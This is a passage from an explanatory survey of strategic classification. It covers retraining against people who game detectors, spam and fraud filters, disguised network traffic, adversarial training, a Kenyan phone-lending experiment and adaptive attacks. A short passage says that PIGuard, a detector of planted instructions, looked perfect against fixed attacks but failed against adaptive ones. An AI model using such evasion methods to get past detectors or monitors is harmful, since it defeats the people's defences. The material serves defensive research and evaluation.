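Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show how standard methods can fail, so the sizes of the losses mean little outside the simulation. The simulation favours retraining in one respect, because everyone responds fully in every round and nothing else changes. The most useful finding may be how much it helps to start with even rough estimates of the costs. When they fitted a rule to estimates that were twice the true size and ignored how one behaviour affects the cost of another, its loss was 10.8. One refit reduced that to 4.4 and a second to 2.5, so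 the programme avoided the rounds with losses of 3,961 and 626.

The final rule fits the original data poorly. When nobody is gaming, its loss is 9.2, compared with 0.27 for ordinary least squares. Its weight on the first behaviour is only 0.49, and its constant term is −1.85, down from +0.2 in the original rule. If people stopped gaming, the average payment would be about 2 points too low, and payments would respond far too weakly to the behaviour that matters most.

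The rule works because people game it. By the same arithmetic as before, their changes add about 0.4 points to most payments and 4.3 to those of the easy gamers, which on average makes up the missing 2 points. In the simulation, the people who can game easily are exactly those whose first behaviour is high. They should get larger payments anyway, so their extra points partly replace the weight that the rule took away. A bank couldn't count on that, since the people who work hardest to pass its detector are mostly the ones it wants to stop. In both cases, though, someone who compared the two rules on old, honest records would reject the better one.

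### When refitting settles down

Perdomo and colleagues worked out a condition under which refitting on the latest round is certain to settle. It settles on a stable rule, meaning one that is the best fit to the records that arrive while it is in use, so that refitting gives the same rule back. The condition is

εβ/γ < 1

The sensitivity ε is how far the records can move, on average, when the detector's settings change by one unit. The smoothness β is how much the slope of the loss, which fitting follows to find the best settings, can change when a record moves by one unit. The curvature γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ limits how far a change in the data can move the best settings.

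If the bank changes its settings by one unit, the records move by up to ε. This changes the slope of the loss by up to εβ, which shifts the best settings by up to εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round's change is smaller than the one before. At 0.5, ten rounds bring the settings about a thousand times closer to the stable rule. At 0.9, it can take 44 rounds to bring them a hundred times closer. These figures assume unlimited data. With a finite sample in each round, the guarantee requires εβ/γ to be below 0.5, and even then the settings only get near the stable rule.

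Fraud can easily break the condition. A thief fakes the reference field only when doing so is profitable, so a small change in the weight the detector gives that field can change hundreds of records at once, which is too large a shift for any modest value of ε to cover.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with data on 18,357 borrowers, who could alter three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Refitting settled within a few rounds when features were hard to alter, and never settled when they were easy to alter. The condition that guarantees settling held only at the setting where altering features was hardest, so refitting can settle in some cases where the theory gives no guarantee.

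Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this guarantee cannot be improved for methods that use only the latest round, because in some problems the settings approach the stable rule no faster than the guaranteed rate. Using older rounds helps. Under slightly different assumptions, averaging the last two rounds is certain to settle when the quantity corresponding to εβ/γ is as high as 1.15. In a credit-scoring simulation, moving from one round to two nearly halved the jump in loss that followed each new release, and each additional round helped less. Under the original assumptions, however, no mixture of past rounds can guarantee more than a halving of the factor by which the error is multiplied each round.

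Choosing between A and B on the pooled data from all rounds so far would only partly help the two-feature bank, because its fraudsters all respond at once. The bank would end up using A in just under a third of rounds and would average about 303 errors, which is fewer than 362 but still well above 200.

Retraining can also settle on a rule that isn't the best one. In the two-feature bank example, the best rule uses B, but it is not stable under retraining. While the bank uses B, nobody fakes A, so A always looks better in the records. A refit would therefore drop B, even though using B is the reason nobody fakes A.

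A stable rule also need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be restated in terms of loans. Half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. The bank predicts that risky borrowers will default with probability ½ + θ and safe ones with probability ½ − θ. It charges risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default, and safe borrowers less, which makes them less likely to default. The true default probabilities are ½ + (0.2 + 0.1θ) for risky borrowers and ½ − (0.2 + 0.1θ) for safe ones.

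The stable value of θ is 0.2/0.9, or 0.222. The bank then predicts that 72.2% of risky borrowers will default, and 72.2% do. The value with the smallest squared error is 0.25. The bank predicts 75% and only 72.5% default, so its forecast is slightly off, but the outcomes themselves have become a little easier to predict. The average loss falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000. Refitting can never find this improvement, because each refit takes the current records as given. (The rule is best only at predicting. The borrowers would presumably prefer fewer defaults.)

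The difference is tiny here because the predictions have little effect. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the settings of any stable rule and any best rule differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. A bank that refits until its rule stops changing will therefore end up close to the best rule if people respond weakly, but the bound allows a large gap if they respond strongly.

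### Four rounds of disguised network traffic

In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tested retraining on classifiers that use the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection to guess which application produced it. In the study, a censor uses such a classifier to block certain applications, and the evader wants blocked traffic to pass as a particular allowed application.

In every round, the evader built a new disguising program against the current classifier. The censor then labeled the disguised connections correctly, mixed them in equal amounts with its original training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch. It used only the latest round's disguised connections.

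| Times the censor had retrained | Passed as the chosen application | Passed as any wrong application |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 55.5% |

The first retraining produced half of the total fall in the first measure. The next three lowered it by 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points, each a little over half the fall before. If the falls kept shrinking at that rate, the evader's success would level off at around 39%, though this forecast rests on only four rounds. Retraining worked much better against three older, cruder methods of disguise, whose success rates fell from 18% to 4.5%, from 60% to 16%, and from 62% to 18%.

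These gains may have come with more false positives. Wu and colleagues warn that a classifier which draws its boundary more tightly around disguised traffic is more likely to block genuine traffic from the allowed applications. But they report only evasion rates for each round, so the increase in false positives, if any, is unknown. The fall from 82% to 44% is therefore hard to judge, since a classifier could also reduce evasion by blocking more of everything.

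The test gave each side an advantage. The evader could see all 30 packets before altering any of them. When it had to decide how to alter each packet as it came, its success against a classifier that did not retrain averaged 33% on the same collection of traffic and under 6% on a collection from mobile phones. The censor got a correct label for every disguised connection right after each round, including the ones that had fooled it, which few real defenders get.

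Giving the classifier more of each connection reduced evasion as much as four rounds of retraining. A classifier given 50 packets cut the evader's success to 43.6% in one step, and one given 100 cut it to 26.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. But the evader did not adapt in this test and kept disguising only the first 30 packets. An evader who knew about the longer window would presumably disguise more.

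### How often to retrain

So far the adversary has moved last. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that who moves last depends on which side updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the best response to it. If the filter is retrained every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a disguise that beats only the current filter is of little use, so spammers have to choose one that will still work after the filter has been retrained on it.

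The two-feature bank can do without knowing the disguise costs if it retrains fast enough. Suppose it learns the true labels at once and can refit before fraudsters change anything again. B makes 200 errors whatever the fraudsters do to the reference field, so the bank can always switch to B and never has to accept more than 200. But the fraudsters can do better than before. If about 150 of them fill in the field, A also makes roughly 200 errors, so the bank has no reason to switch to B, and around 175 frauds get through, compared with 100 under B.

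Zrnic and colleagues found a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, when people can alter their features but not the true outcome. Both sides did at least as well when the population moved first and the fast-updating institution followed as when the institution moved first. Their proofs assume that one side updates much faster than the other and that both learn from experience in a reasonable way.

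It is difficult to get labels that quickly. Suppose fraudsters need a week to find a new disguise and the bank hears about most frauds after a month. Even if the bank refits every day, the fraudsters still adapt faster. The daily refits would treat most of the newly disguised frauds as honest payments and, as in the 59% calculation, could confirm a rule that had already failed. The time it takes to get reliable labels therefore limits how often retraining is useful, even if each refit takes little computing.

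People can also exploit fast updating itself. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen. An adversary can similarly manipulate a detector by planting training records, and frequent refits bring those records into use sooner. People can also learn the rule from more frequent enforcement. Björkegren and colleagues mention a study of Chilean fish vendors who, when inspectors stepped up checks on a banned species, learned how the checks worked and got better at avoiding them.

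The simulation and the traffic study both suggest that the first few refits after adversaries change their methods help much more than later ones. A bank should therefore refit soon after it has good labels for a new kind of fraud. It should also keep the records from earlier rounds so that old disguises don't start working again.

The defender should also record how many errors each detector makes while in use. After two rounds, the two-feature bank has seen rule A make 525 errors in use and rule B make 200, which is enough information to stop switching. It keeps switching only because it ignores these counts and compares both rules on the latest records.

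## Fitting the detector to the expected response, and testing it

A bank that retrains its model is always correcting for disguises people have already used. If it can predict how people will respond to a rule, it can account for that response when it fits the rule. Dalvi and colleagues did this for their spam filter in 2004, and later researchers extended the idea to published rules, neural networks and a field experiment with real people.

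### Adding up the possible originals

The filter that Dalvi and colleagues built still compares how common a message is in spam with how common it is in good mail. Its estimate for good mail is unchanged, because people who send good mail don't disguise it, but its estimate for spam now covers two cases. The spammer may have written the message as it stands, or may have written one that the plain filter would have stopped and then changed it into this one, because this disguise took the least effort.

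The defender can solve the spammer's problem as well as the spammer can, and so can work out which originals would end up as which messages. If A(x) is what the spammer sends when the original is x, then

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x with A(x) = x′

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain message accounts for 4 in every 10,000 good messages and 2 in every 10,000 undisguised spam messages. The odds that it is spam are 0.5, so the plain filter passes it, since it flags a message only when the odds exceed 5.5. Now suppose this message is also the easiest disguise for three others that the plain filter would stop, and that these account for 10, 15 and 5 in every 10,000 spam messages. Once spammers disguise their mail, 32 in every 10,000 spam messages look like this one. The odds rise to 8, so the aware filter stops it.

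A real message has far too many possible originals to check one by one, but two facts shorten the search. First, a spammer who wants the easiest disguise makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must produce a message that the plain filter stops. The defender can ignore every word that fails this test. Second, if a spammer would make three changes to reach a message, another spammer whose original already had one or two of those changes would end up at the same message. So if the sum includes originals that differ from the message by several changes, it must also include some that differ by only one. Dalvi and colleagues added up only the single-change originals, which gives a lower limit on the true total. They found that this worked well and took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

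The aware filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam, whereas the plain filter had missed all of them once the spammer added words. The table shows how many the aware filter missed at each penalty for blocking a good message.

| Spammer's method | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Words added, priced by length | 94 | 124 | 165 |
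| Synonyms swapped | 164 | 196 | 229 |

When the spammer added words, the aware filter missed almost exactly as many spam messages as the plain filter had missed when the spammer changed nothing, so adding words no longer helped the spammer. The spam it still missed was probably the spam that could already get past the plain filter unchanged. It blocked only one good message, in the synonym test with the lowest penalty.

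These results depend on five assumptions:

- Both sides know each other's costs and gains, and the fitted model.
- The spammer believes the filter is the plain one.
- The spammer always uses the cheapest disguise, and only when it is worth the cost.
- Nobody has poisoned the training data.
- Changing a word in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.

The third assumption explains why the aware filter stopped so few good messages. Under this assumption, a spammer never sends a message that the plain filter would stop if a worthwhile disguise exists. The formula therefore assigns such a message zero probability of being spam, and the aware filter passes it, however much it looks like an advertisement. A spammer who never adapted would therefore do better against the aware filter than against the plain one. The experiment could not reveal this, because its spammer always adapted.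 A cautious defender could assume that some spammers don't disguise their messages, and the formula would then assign some probability of spam to the undisguised message.

The second assumption fails as soon as spammers learn about the new filter. Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, but the number of possible filters makes this impractical. With just five yes/no features, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to divide them into spam and good mail. The researchers therefore analysed only one move by each side.

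### Committing to a published rule

Hardt and colleagues avoided the problem of who knows what by assuming that everybody sees the rule. The designer publishes a rule and commits to it, and people then respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The designer looks for a strategy-robust rule, meaning the one that will work best after people respond. Commitment matters because that rule may not look best afterwards. The two-feature bank, for instance, has to keep rule B even when the latest records make rule A look better.

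In their game, a person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 from being rejected, so anyone will pay up to 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The designer's task is easy if costs are separable. In the simplest case, this means that every possible record has its own price g, and a person who moves from one record to another pays the difference:

c(x, y) = max(0, g(y) − g(x))

A family with 50 books that wants 100 has to buy 50 more, but a family with too many can hide some for free.

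Under such costs, a complicated rule has no advantage over a simple cutoff. A person who needs to change their record to pass will choose the accepted record with the lowest price, so only that price affects who gets in. The designer can therefore accept every record with at least that price, and exactly the same people will pass.

We still have to choose the cutoff. Suppose a school can see only how many books an applicant's family owns. It has records for 500 past pupils, 100 at each of five levels of book ownership. Of the pupils from homes with 20 books, 10 did well, compared with 30 from homes with 80 books, 60 with 140, 80 with 200 and 90 with 260. Admitting only pupils from homes with at least 140 books would have produced 110 errors, the fewest possible, by turning away 40 pupils who did well and admitting 70 who did not.

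Now suppose a book costs £2 and a place at the school is worth £200 to any family, so a family will buy up to 100 books. If the school publishes a cutoff of 140, families with 80 books buy 60 more, and errors rise to 150. If it publishes a cutoff of 190, those families would have to spend £220, so they don't try. Families with 140 books spend £100 and get in. The school admits the pupils it wanted in the first place, and errors fall back to 110.

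The general method likewise uses past records to find the cutoff that works best on people's original records, then raises the published cutoff by the amount people will pay to change them. This takes little computation, even when an accurate ordinary classifier is very hard to find, because the labelled records are needed only to choose one number. But the rule ranks people only by price, so it can't use a feature that predicts well but costs nothing to change.

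### When costs are not separable

In many settings, how hard it is to reach a record depends on where a person starts, in ways that a single difficulty score per record cannot capture. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard, even if the designer knows the truth about every person, so collecting more data would not help.

Their proof uses only two nonzero costs for changing a record, 1.5 and 2.5. For a gain of 2, everyone will make a change that costs 1.5, but nobody will make one that costs 2.5. Accepting one record therefore also lets in everyone who can reach it at a cost of 1.5. The groups let in by different records may overlap and include both people the designer wants and people the designer doesn't, so the designer can't judge each record separately. A method for choosing the best set of records to accept would also solve 3SAT, the problem of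 deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once.

The result concerns the worst case, and it rules out coming within a small margin of the best rule, where that margin shrinks as the population grows. Designers can also partly avoid this problem by searching over k cutoffs at once, because any cost function on a finite set of records is the smallest of some number k of separable ones. With 1,000 past records, this means roughly a million combinations for k = 2 but 10¹⁵ for k = 5.

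Hardt and colleagues tried the simple version on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 features and relied on their judgment to set how much a spammer would lose by changing each one. Removing a link or a phone number counted as a large loss, because the message then no longer served its purpose, while adding words counted as a small one.

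They then gave the simulated spammers different costs from those the designer had assumed. In one set of tests, the assumed weights pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones, and the true costs included a non-separable term. The strategy-robust rule still beat a standard linear classifier once there was even a little gaming. A mixture of the two often did better than either, because it treated the standard classifier's score as one more feature that was costly to change. This makes sense, since a rule based only on the costs of changing features ignores much of the information in the labels. But the experiment tested only one kind of mistake about costs, and it did not test how real spammers behave.

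### Training on the worst case

Neural networks have too many settings for a search over cutoffs, and their designers often can't say what an adversary wants. The usual approach is adversarial training. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) cites 2017 work by Madry and colleagues for this method. Adversarial training applies the worst-case objective described earlier, in which the loss on each record is the largest that an allowed change could cause.

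For each record in a small training batch, the computer searches for the allowed change that most increases the current network's error. It then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error on the changed records, keeping their true labels, and goes on to the next batch. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used seven steps for this search, each changing a pixel by up to 2 levels out of 255, and kept every pixel within 8 levels of its original value.

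When a bank retrains its detector in the ordinary way, it learns from disguises that fraudsters designed for the previous version. In adversarial training, the computer designs new disguises after every small adjustment to the network, so each version learns from attacks on itself. The bank in the two-feature example would see that rule A fails under attack before releasing it.

Adversarial training needs less information than the other two methods, only a list of permitted changes. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues requires the probability of every original message and the spammer's gain, and the rule of Hardt and colleagues requires an estimate of the effort needed to produce each record. But adversarial training normally allows the same changes to a £20 payment as to a £2,000 one, though a fraudster would spend much more effort on the second. It also usually alters honest records to make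 them look as suspicious as possible, though honest customers would not do this.

Guarding against such changes can reduce accuracy on ordinary records. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's original network classified 93.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but a copy that they trained on attacks got 85.7%. The protection also depends on how well the search finds attacks, because the network never learns to resist the worst change if the search misses it.

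### An experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues set out to measure how hard it is for people to change their records, instead of assuming it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, which use an applicant's calls, texts and other phone activity to decide whether to offer a small loan.

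In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, or deducted money for it. Comparing the two kinds of week shows how much people change their behaviour for a given reward. In the model, a person who gets β for each extra action raises their weekly total by β/c, where c is the cost to be measured.

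The table shows some of the costs from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study. The last column is 1/c, because a Kenyan shilling was then worth about one US cent.

| Behaviour | Cost c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
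| Calls made that went unanswered | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Different people who sent a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People also differed in their ability to game the predictor. The model estimates that those at the 90th percentile find gaming twice as easy as those at the 10th. This variation causes most of the damage, as it did in the simulation of retraining.

The researchers then fitted rules to predict traits such as income and intelligence. The standard rule minimised squared error on the unrewarded weeks. The strategy-robust rule minimised the error expected after people responded:

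average of (yᵢ − α − β · (xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β))²

Here yᵢ is the payment person i ought to get, xᵢ is their natural behaviour, and Cᵢ⁻¹β is the change in behaviour the rule causes. The weights β appear twice because they determine both how the rule scores behaviour and how people change their behaviour in response. For income, the standard rule subtracted 0.40 shillings for each text sent and added 0.63 for each call made. The strategy-robust rule subtracted only 0.11 per text, because texts are easy to change, but still added 0.54 per call.

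In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as being a high earner. Some knew only the trait, while others also saw the exact formula and had a calculator to try out different behaviour. When participants saw the formula, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that raised their payment, compared with 39% when they did not.

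The next table gives the typical difference, in dollars, between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the traits.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without rewards | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast for disclosure | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that switching to a strategy-robust rule reduced this increase to about 8%, still measured against the standard rule's error when secret. The 2025 version of their paper revises the 8% to 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%. Disclosure raised the strategy-robust rule's own error by about 11%.

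In the direct comparison, between the two disclosed rules, the strategy-robust rule had an 11% smaller error. The difference across all traits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but the smaller difference for income alone could easily be (p = 0.495). The researchers had to use preliminary cost estimates during the experiment, and a calculation error slightly distorted the rules for part of it. They estimate that the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement their final method would have offered.

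Phone use was a poor guide to these traits. Ten measures of it explained only 2.6% of the variation in income, which makes the typical error about 1.3% smaller than if everyone had received the same payment. Disclosure raised the standard rule's error for income by 3.5%, enough to cancel that advantage, though each of these groups had fewer than 100 weekly results. The experiment is good evidence that anticipating people's responses reduces the harm those responses do, but weaker evidence about how much a lender with a more accurate score would gain.

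### Mistaken costs

All of these methods require some idea of how much effort or money a disguise takes, and few defenders can pay 1,557 people to find out. A fraud team also can't recruit a random sample of people who commit fraud.

Rough estimates of costs may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards for various behaviours. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares rules built from the guesses with rules built from the measured costs. The guesses overstated the cost of sending a text about a hundredfold, yet for income the resulting rule got around 80% of the forecast benefit of using measured costs, though for intelligence it got none. Both figures come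 from the model of behaviour, since nobody tried these rules on participants.

A mistake about fraudsters' costs matters most when it changes which disguises seem worthwhile. Getting a fraud past the two-feature bank is worth 10, and filling in the reference field costs 1. If the bank estimated this cost at 5, it would still expect fraudsters to fill in the field, so it would choose rule B and make 200 errors. If it estimated the cost at 20, it would choose rule A and make 525. In the 2020 simulation, where costs rise smoothly, even a rule fitted to doubled costs did far better than the standard one.

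The Kenyan model predicted much more gaming of the standard rules than occurred. It forecast an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. Its forecast for the strategy-robust rules was far closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13, partly because those rules put little weight on the behaviours that were easiest to change, and so depended less on how people changed them.

Overestimating the response also hurts performance, because the defender discards good evidence. The strategy-robust rules did about 2% worse than the standard ones in weeks when nobody had a reason to adapt, and the rule in the 2020 simulation did far worse under the same conditions.

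### What honest people pay

The school in the example recovered its accuracy by raising the cutoff to 190 books, but the families of the pupils it wanted to admit, who have 140 books at home, now have to spend £100 on books that nobody needs. Björkegren and colleagues cite Milli and others (2019) among the researchers who have studied how strategic behaviour affects fairness.

The next table works out the spending for three published cutoffs. Each has 500 applicants, 100 from homes with each number of books.

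| Published cutoff | Errors | Spent by all families | Spent by families whose child would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 books | 150 | £12,000 | £3,600 |
| 190 books | 110 | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| 230 books | 110 | £24,000 | £15,600 |

Raising the cutoff from 140 to 190 lowers total spending, because families with 80 books stop trying. But the families of pupils who would do well spend two-thirds more. A cutoff of 230 admits the same pupils as 190 but makes families spend more than twice as much. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the designer has no reason to prefer 190, because the designer's payoff counts only correct decisions.

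Björkegren and colleagues suggest adding what people spend on manipulation to the loss the designer minimises. The school would then choose the lowest cutoff that keeps out families with 80 books, and might accept a few more errors to spare families the expense. They point out that a company might not do this, because it can be satisfied with an accurate test even if everyone wastes effort on it. A government would have more reason to include that wasted effort in the loss.

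The burden is worse when some families have less money than others. If some families with 140 books can spend no more than £80, a cutoff of 190 excludes them while equally qualified families with more money get in. The school then makes new errors, all affecting poorer families. Counting everybody's spending equally wouldn't fix this, because a family that gives up spends nothing.

For a bank, the equivalent burden is the extra check or delay that an honest customer faces. To avoid this, the bank has to consider both how hard a feature is for fraudsters to fake and how much it burdens customers who don't already have it.

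### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Any of these defences can look better in a test than it is. A developer usually collects a set of attacks, adds the defence and counts how many still succeed. But their designers were trying to beat a different detector, so the test shows only that the defence stops old attacks. That is how PIGuard, the detector of planted instructions, could look perfect against fixed attacks and still fail against adaptive ones.

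Image recognition researchers learned this from a series of failures. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner described how they had bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined adaptive attacks on later defences. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite both papers for the principle that an attacker who knows how a detector works can aim for a wrong classification and a low detector score at the same time. In an adaptive test, the attacker has this knowledge and designs the attack against the defence.

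In their own study, they kept an image classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to judge whether to trust each classification. They trained the verifier on images that fooled the classifier and also challenged the verifier. The verifier rejects an image if it assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of unaltered images.

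They compared the detector with four simpler ones, which looked for low confidence or unusual activity inside the classifier. They tested each detector against an attack designed to target its score. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and got past the detector, for three collections of images.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simpler detectors, limited change per pixel | 98–100% | 97–99% | About 100% |
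| Verifier, limited change per pixel | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, limited total change | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The simpler detectors not only missed the attacks but also tended to rank attacked images as more normal than real ones. On CIFAR-10, one detector did this in over 99% of comparisons between an attacked image and a randomly chosen real one. The attacker had pushed the scores well past the threshold, so a defender who moved the threshold to catch the attacked images would have rejected the real ones first.

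The verifier did much better, though more than half of the attacks still got through. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the verifier against attacks on itself. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the bypass rate from 54% to 99.8%. Another component, which made the training images resemble real members of the wrong class inside the network, improved accuracy on ordinary images but let slightly more attacks through.

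The verifier had trained only against attacks that could alter every pixel by a small amount. The attack in the last row could alter some pixels more, as long as the total change stayed within a limit, and it got past the verifier about 95% of the time on two of the three collections. Two other attacks that were new to the verifier but obeyed the original limit did no better than the one it had trained on. Adding more attacks under the original limit would have made the test look more thorough without revealing this weakness.

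An adaptive test should therefore try more than one kind of limit, including some that the defence was not designed to handle. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also recommend checking that the altered records stay within the stated limits and reporting how often the attack fools the underlying classifier. Without that rate, a weak attack can make a defence look strong. Some defences disrupt the attacker's search, for example by making the score almost flat, so the search fails even though easy disguises exist. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the tester needed a better one, although a single success is enough to prove that the defence can be evaded.

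By this standard, the test of the aware spam filter was not adaptive, because the spammer who failed to get past it had designed the disguises for the plain filter, as the second assumption requires. Even in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the spammer designed its disguises against a simpler copy of the aware filter. The review-spam experiment meets the standard more easily, because its simulated spammers responded to the published rule itself and had costs that the designer did not know.

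The Kenyan experiment goes further, because real people chose their own responses to rules they could read. But they had less than a week for each rule and could earn only about $10. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a press report about a more determined man, who spent several months studying which loans a phone-based lender approved, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

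## Secrecy, randomness and features that are hard to fake

The man with 30 SIM cards needed several months because he had to work out the lender's rule from its decisions. If the lender had published the rule, he could have read it in an afternoon. A bank can anticipate how people will respond to a rule when fitting it, but it can also hide the rule, vary it at random, check whether the information in a record is true, and choose features that are hard to fake.

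### What secrecy buys

In the Kenyan experiment, people gamed the standard rule much less effectively while its formula was secret. Secrecy also doesn't reduce accuracy while it lasts, because the owner can keep the rule that best fits unaltered records. Suppose the school that selects pupils by the number of books at home hides its cutoff of 140, and no family guesses that books matter. The school makes 110 errors, the same number as with the published cutoff of 190, but no family buys books it doesn't need.

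But secret rules can leak, and outsiders can probe them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German project that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that this kind of copying is generally feasible. If the defender can efficiently learn a good rule from some family of rules, an adversary who sees enough records and verdicts can learn the defender's rule as precisely as they like. The adversary's task is easier than the defender's, because one rule in the family matches the defender's verdicts perfectly, while perhaps none matches the real-world outcomes the defender has to predict.

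The theorem assumes that the adversary can see how the model classifies ordinary records. This is realistic for email because anyone can open an account and see what lands in the spam folder. A thief rarely sees what a bank decides about other people's payments, so a bank's model should stay secret longer than a spam filter.

### When hiding a rule hurts its owner

A strategy-robust rule sets a higher cutoff to allow for people's responses, and it may go wrong if they don't know the cutoff. Suppose the school hides the robust cutoff of 190, and families guess that it is 185. Families with 140 books buy 45 more for £90 and fall five short. The school turns away all 100 of their children, 60 of whom would have done well. If it had published the cutoff, it would have admitted all 100 and made 40 errors. Hiding the cutoff therefore raises its total from 110 errors to 130. A guess above 240 would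 have the same effect, because these families would then think a place was out of reach.

Ghalme and colleagues call the difference the price of opacity:

price = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the rule in use, f̂ is what people believe it to be, and err is the share of people the rule misjudges after they act on that belief. For the school, the increase in err is 20 in 500, or 4 percentage points.

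A wrong guess can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, because anyone able to pass would have done so if they had known the rule. Let E be the share of people who fail for this reason. Failing those who deserved to pass creates new errors, while failing the others corrects errors the published rule would have made. The corrections can't exceed the published rule's error rate e, so secrecy raises the error rate by at least E − 2e. The error rate certainly rises if E is more than twice e. It can also rise when E is smaller, as it does for the school, where E is 20% and e is 22%.

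E can be large even when people know the rule quite well. People who respond to a cutoff make the smallest change they think will get them past it, so they cluster near it, where a small mistake about the rule can change the outcome. In a simulation by Ghalme and colleagues, people's estimates of the rule became nearly perfect after about 30 examples, but the extra error caused by secrecy levelled off at around 30 percentage points.

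They also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants learned the rule from the outcomes of other applications and then adjusted features such as the amount requested. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 points when each applicant had seen only a few outcomes, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few outcomes, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the good applicants whom a published rule would have approved. One simulated applicant would have got the loan with the original application, but changed it after seeing mostly rejections and was turned down. The labels were the website's own risk scores, not repayments, so the experiment is better evidence of how people misread a rule than of how much a lender would lose.

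The same reasoning favours secrecy in fraud detection. If honest customers don't alter their payments, only fraudsters get caught by guessing the rule wrongly, and each such mistake helps the bank. A bank should publish a rule only when it needs honest customers to act on it, as with the identity check at a branch.

Secrecy can also slow the owner's learning. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as applicants do when a university publishes only last year's cutoffs. If a published rule leaves an applicant no way to pass, they have no reason to change their record, so the university sees the true one. Under a secret rule, the same applicant may change their record in vain. The university then learns less from its mistake, because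 the altered record could have come from several different originals.

In the worst cases, this multiplies the number of mistakes by about k. Long memories can have a similar effect. If people give each past rule 90% as much weight as the one after it, the newest rule makes up only a tenth of their guess, and mistakes can rise tenfold. These results apply to learners that don't randomise and that face the least favourable sequence of people, and they assume that some rule in the family would judge everyone correctly. They show that hiding a rule can greatly increase mistakes, but not how often it does.

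### A limit that changes every day

A bank can publish its general method and still leave a thief uncertain by choosing part of the rule at random. Suppose it blocks payments above a certain limit when they go from an unfamiliar phone to a new payee. If the limit is always £1,000, a thief who knows it takes £1,000 every time. If the bank instead picks £400, £600, £800 or £1,000 each morning, with equal chances, a thief with one stolen account and a single attempt doesn't know which limit applies.

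| Amount sent | Chance that it passes | Average amount taken |
|---|---|---|
| £400 | 100% | £400 |
| £600 | 75% | £450 |
| £800 | 50% | £400 |
| £1,000 | 25% | £250 |

The thief's best choice is £600, which brings in £450 on average.

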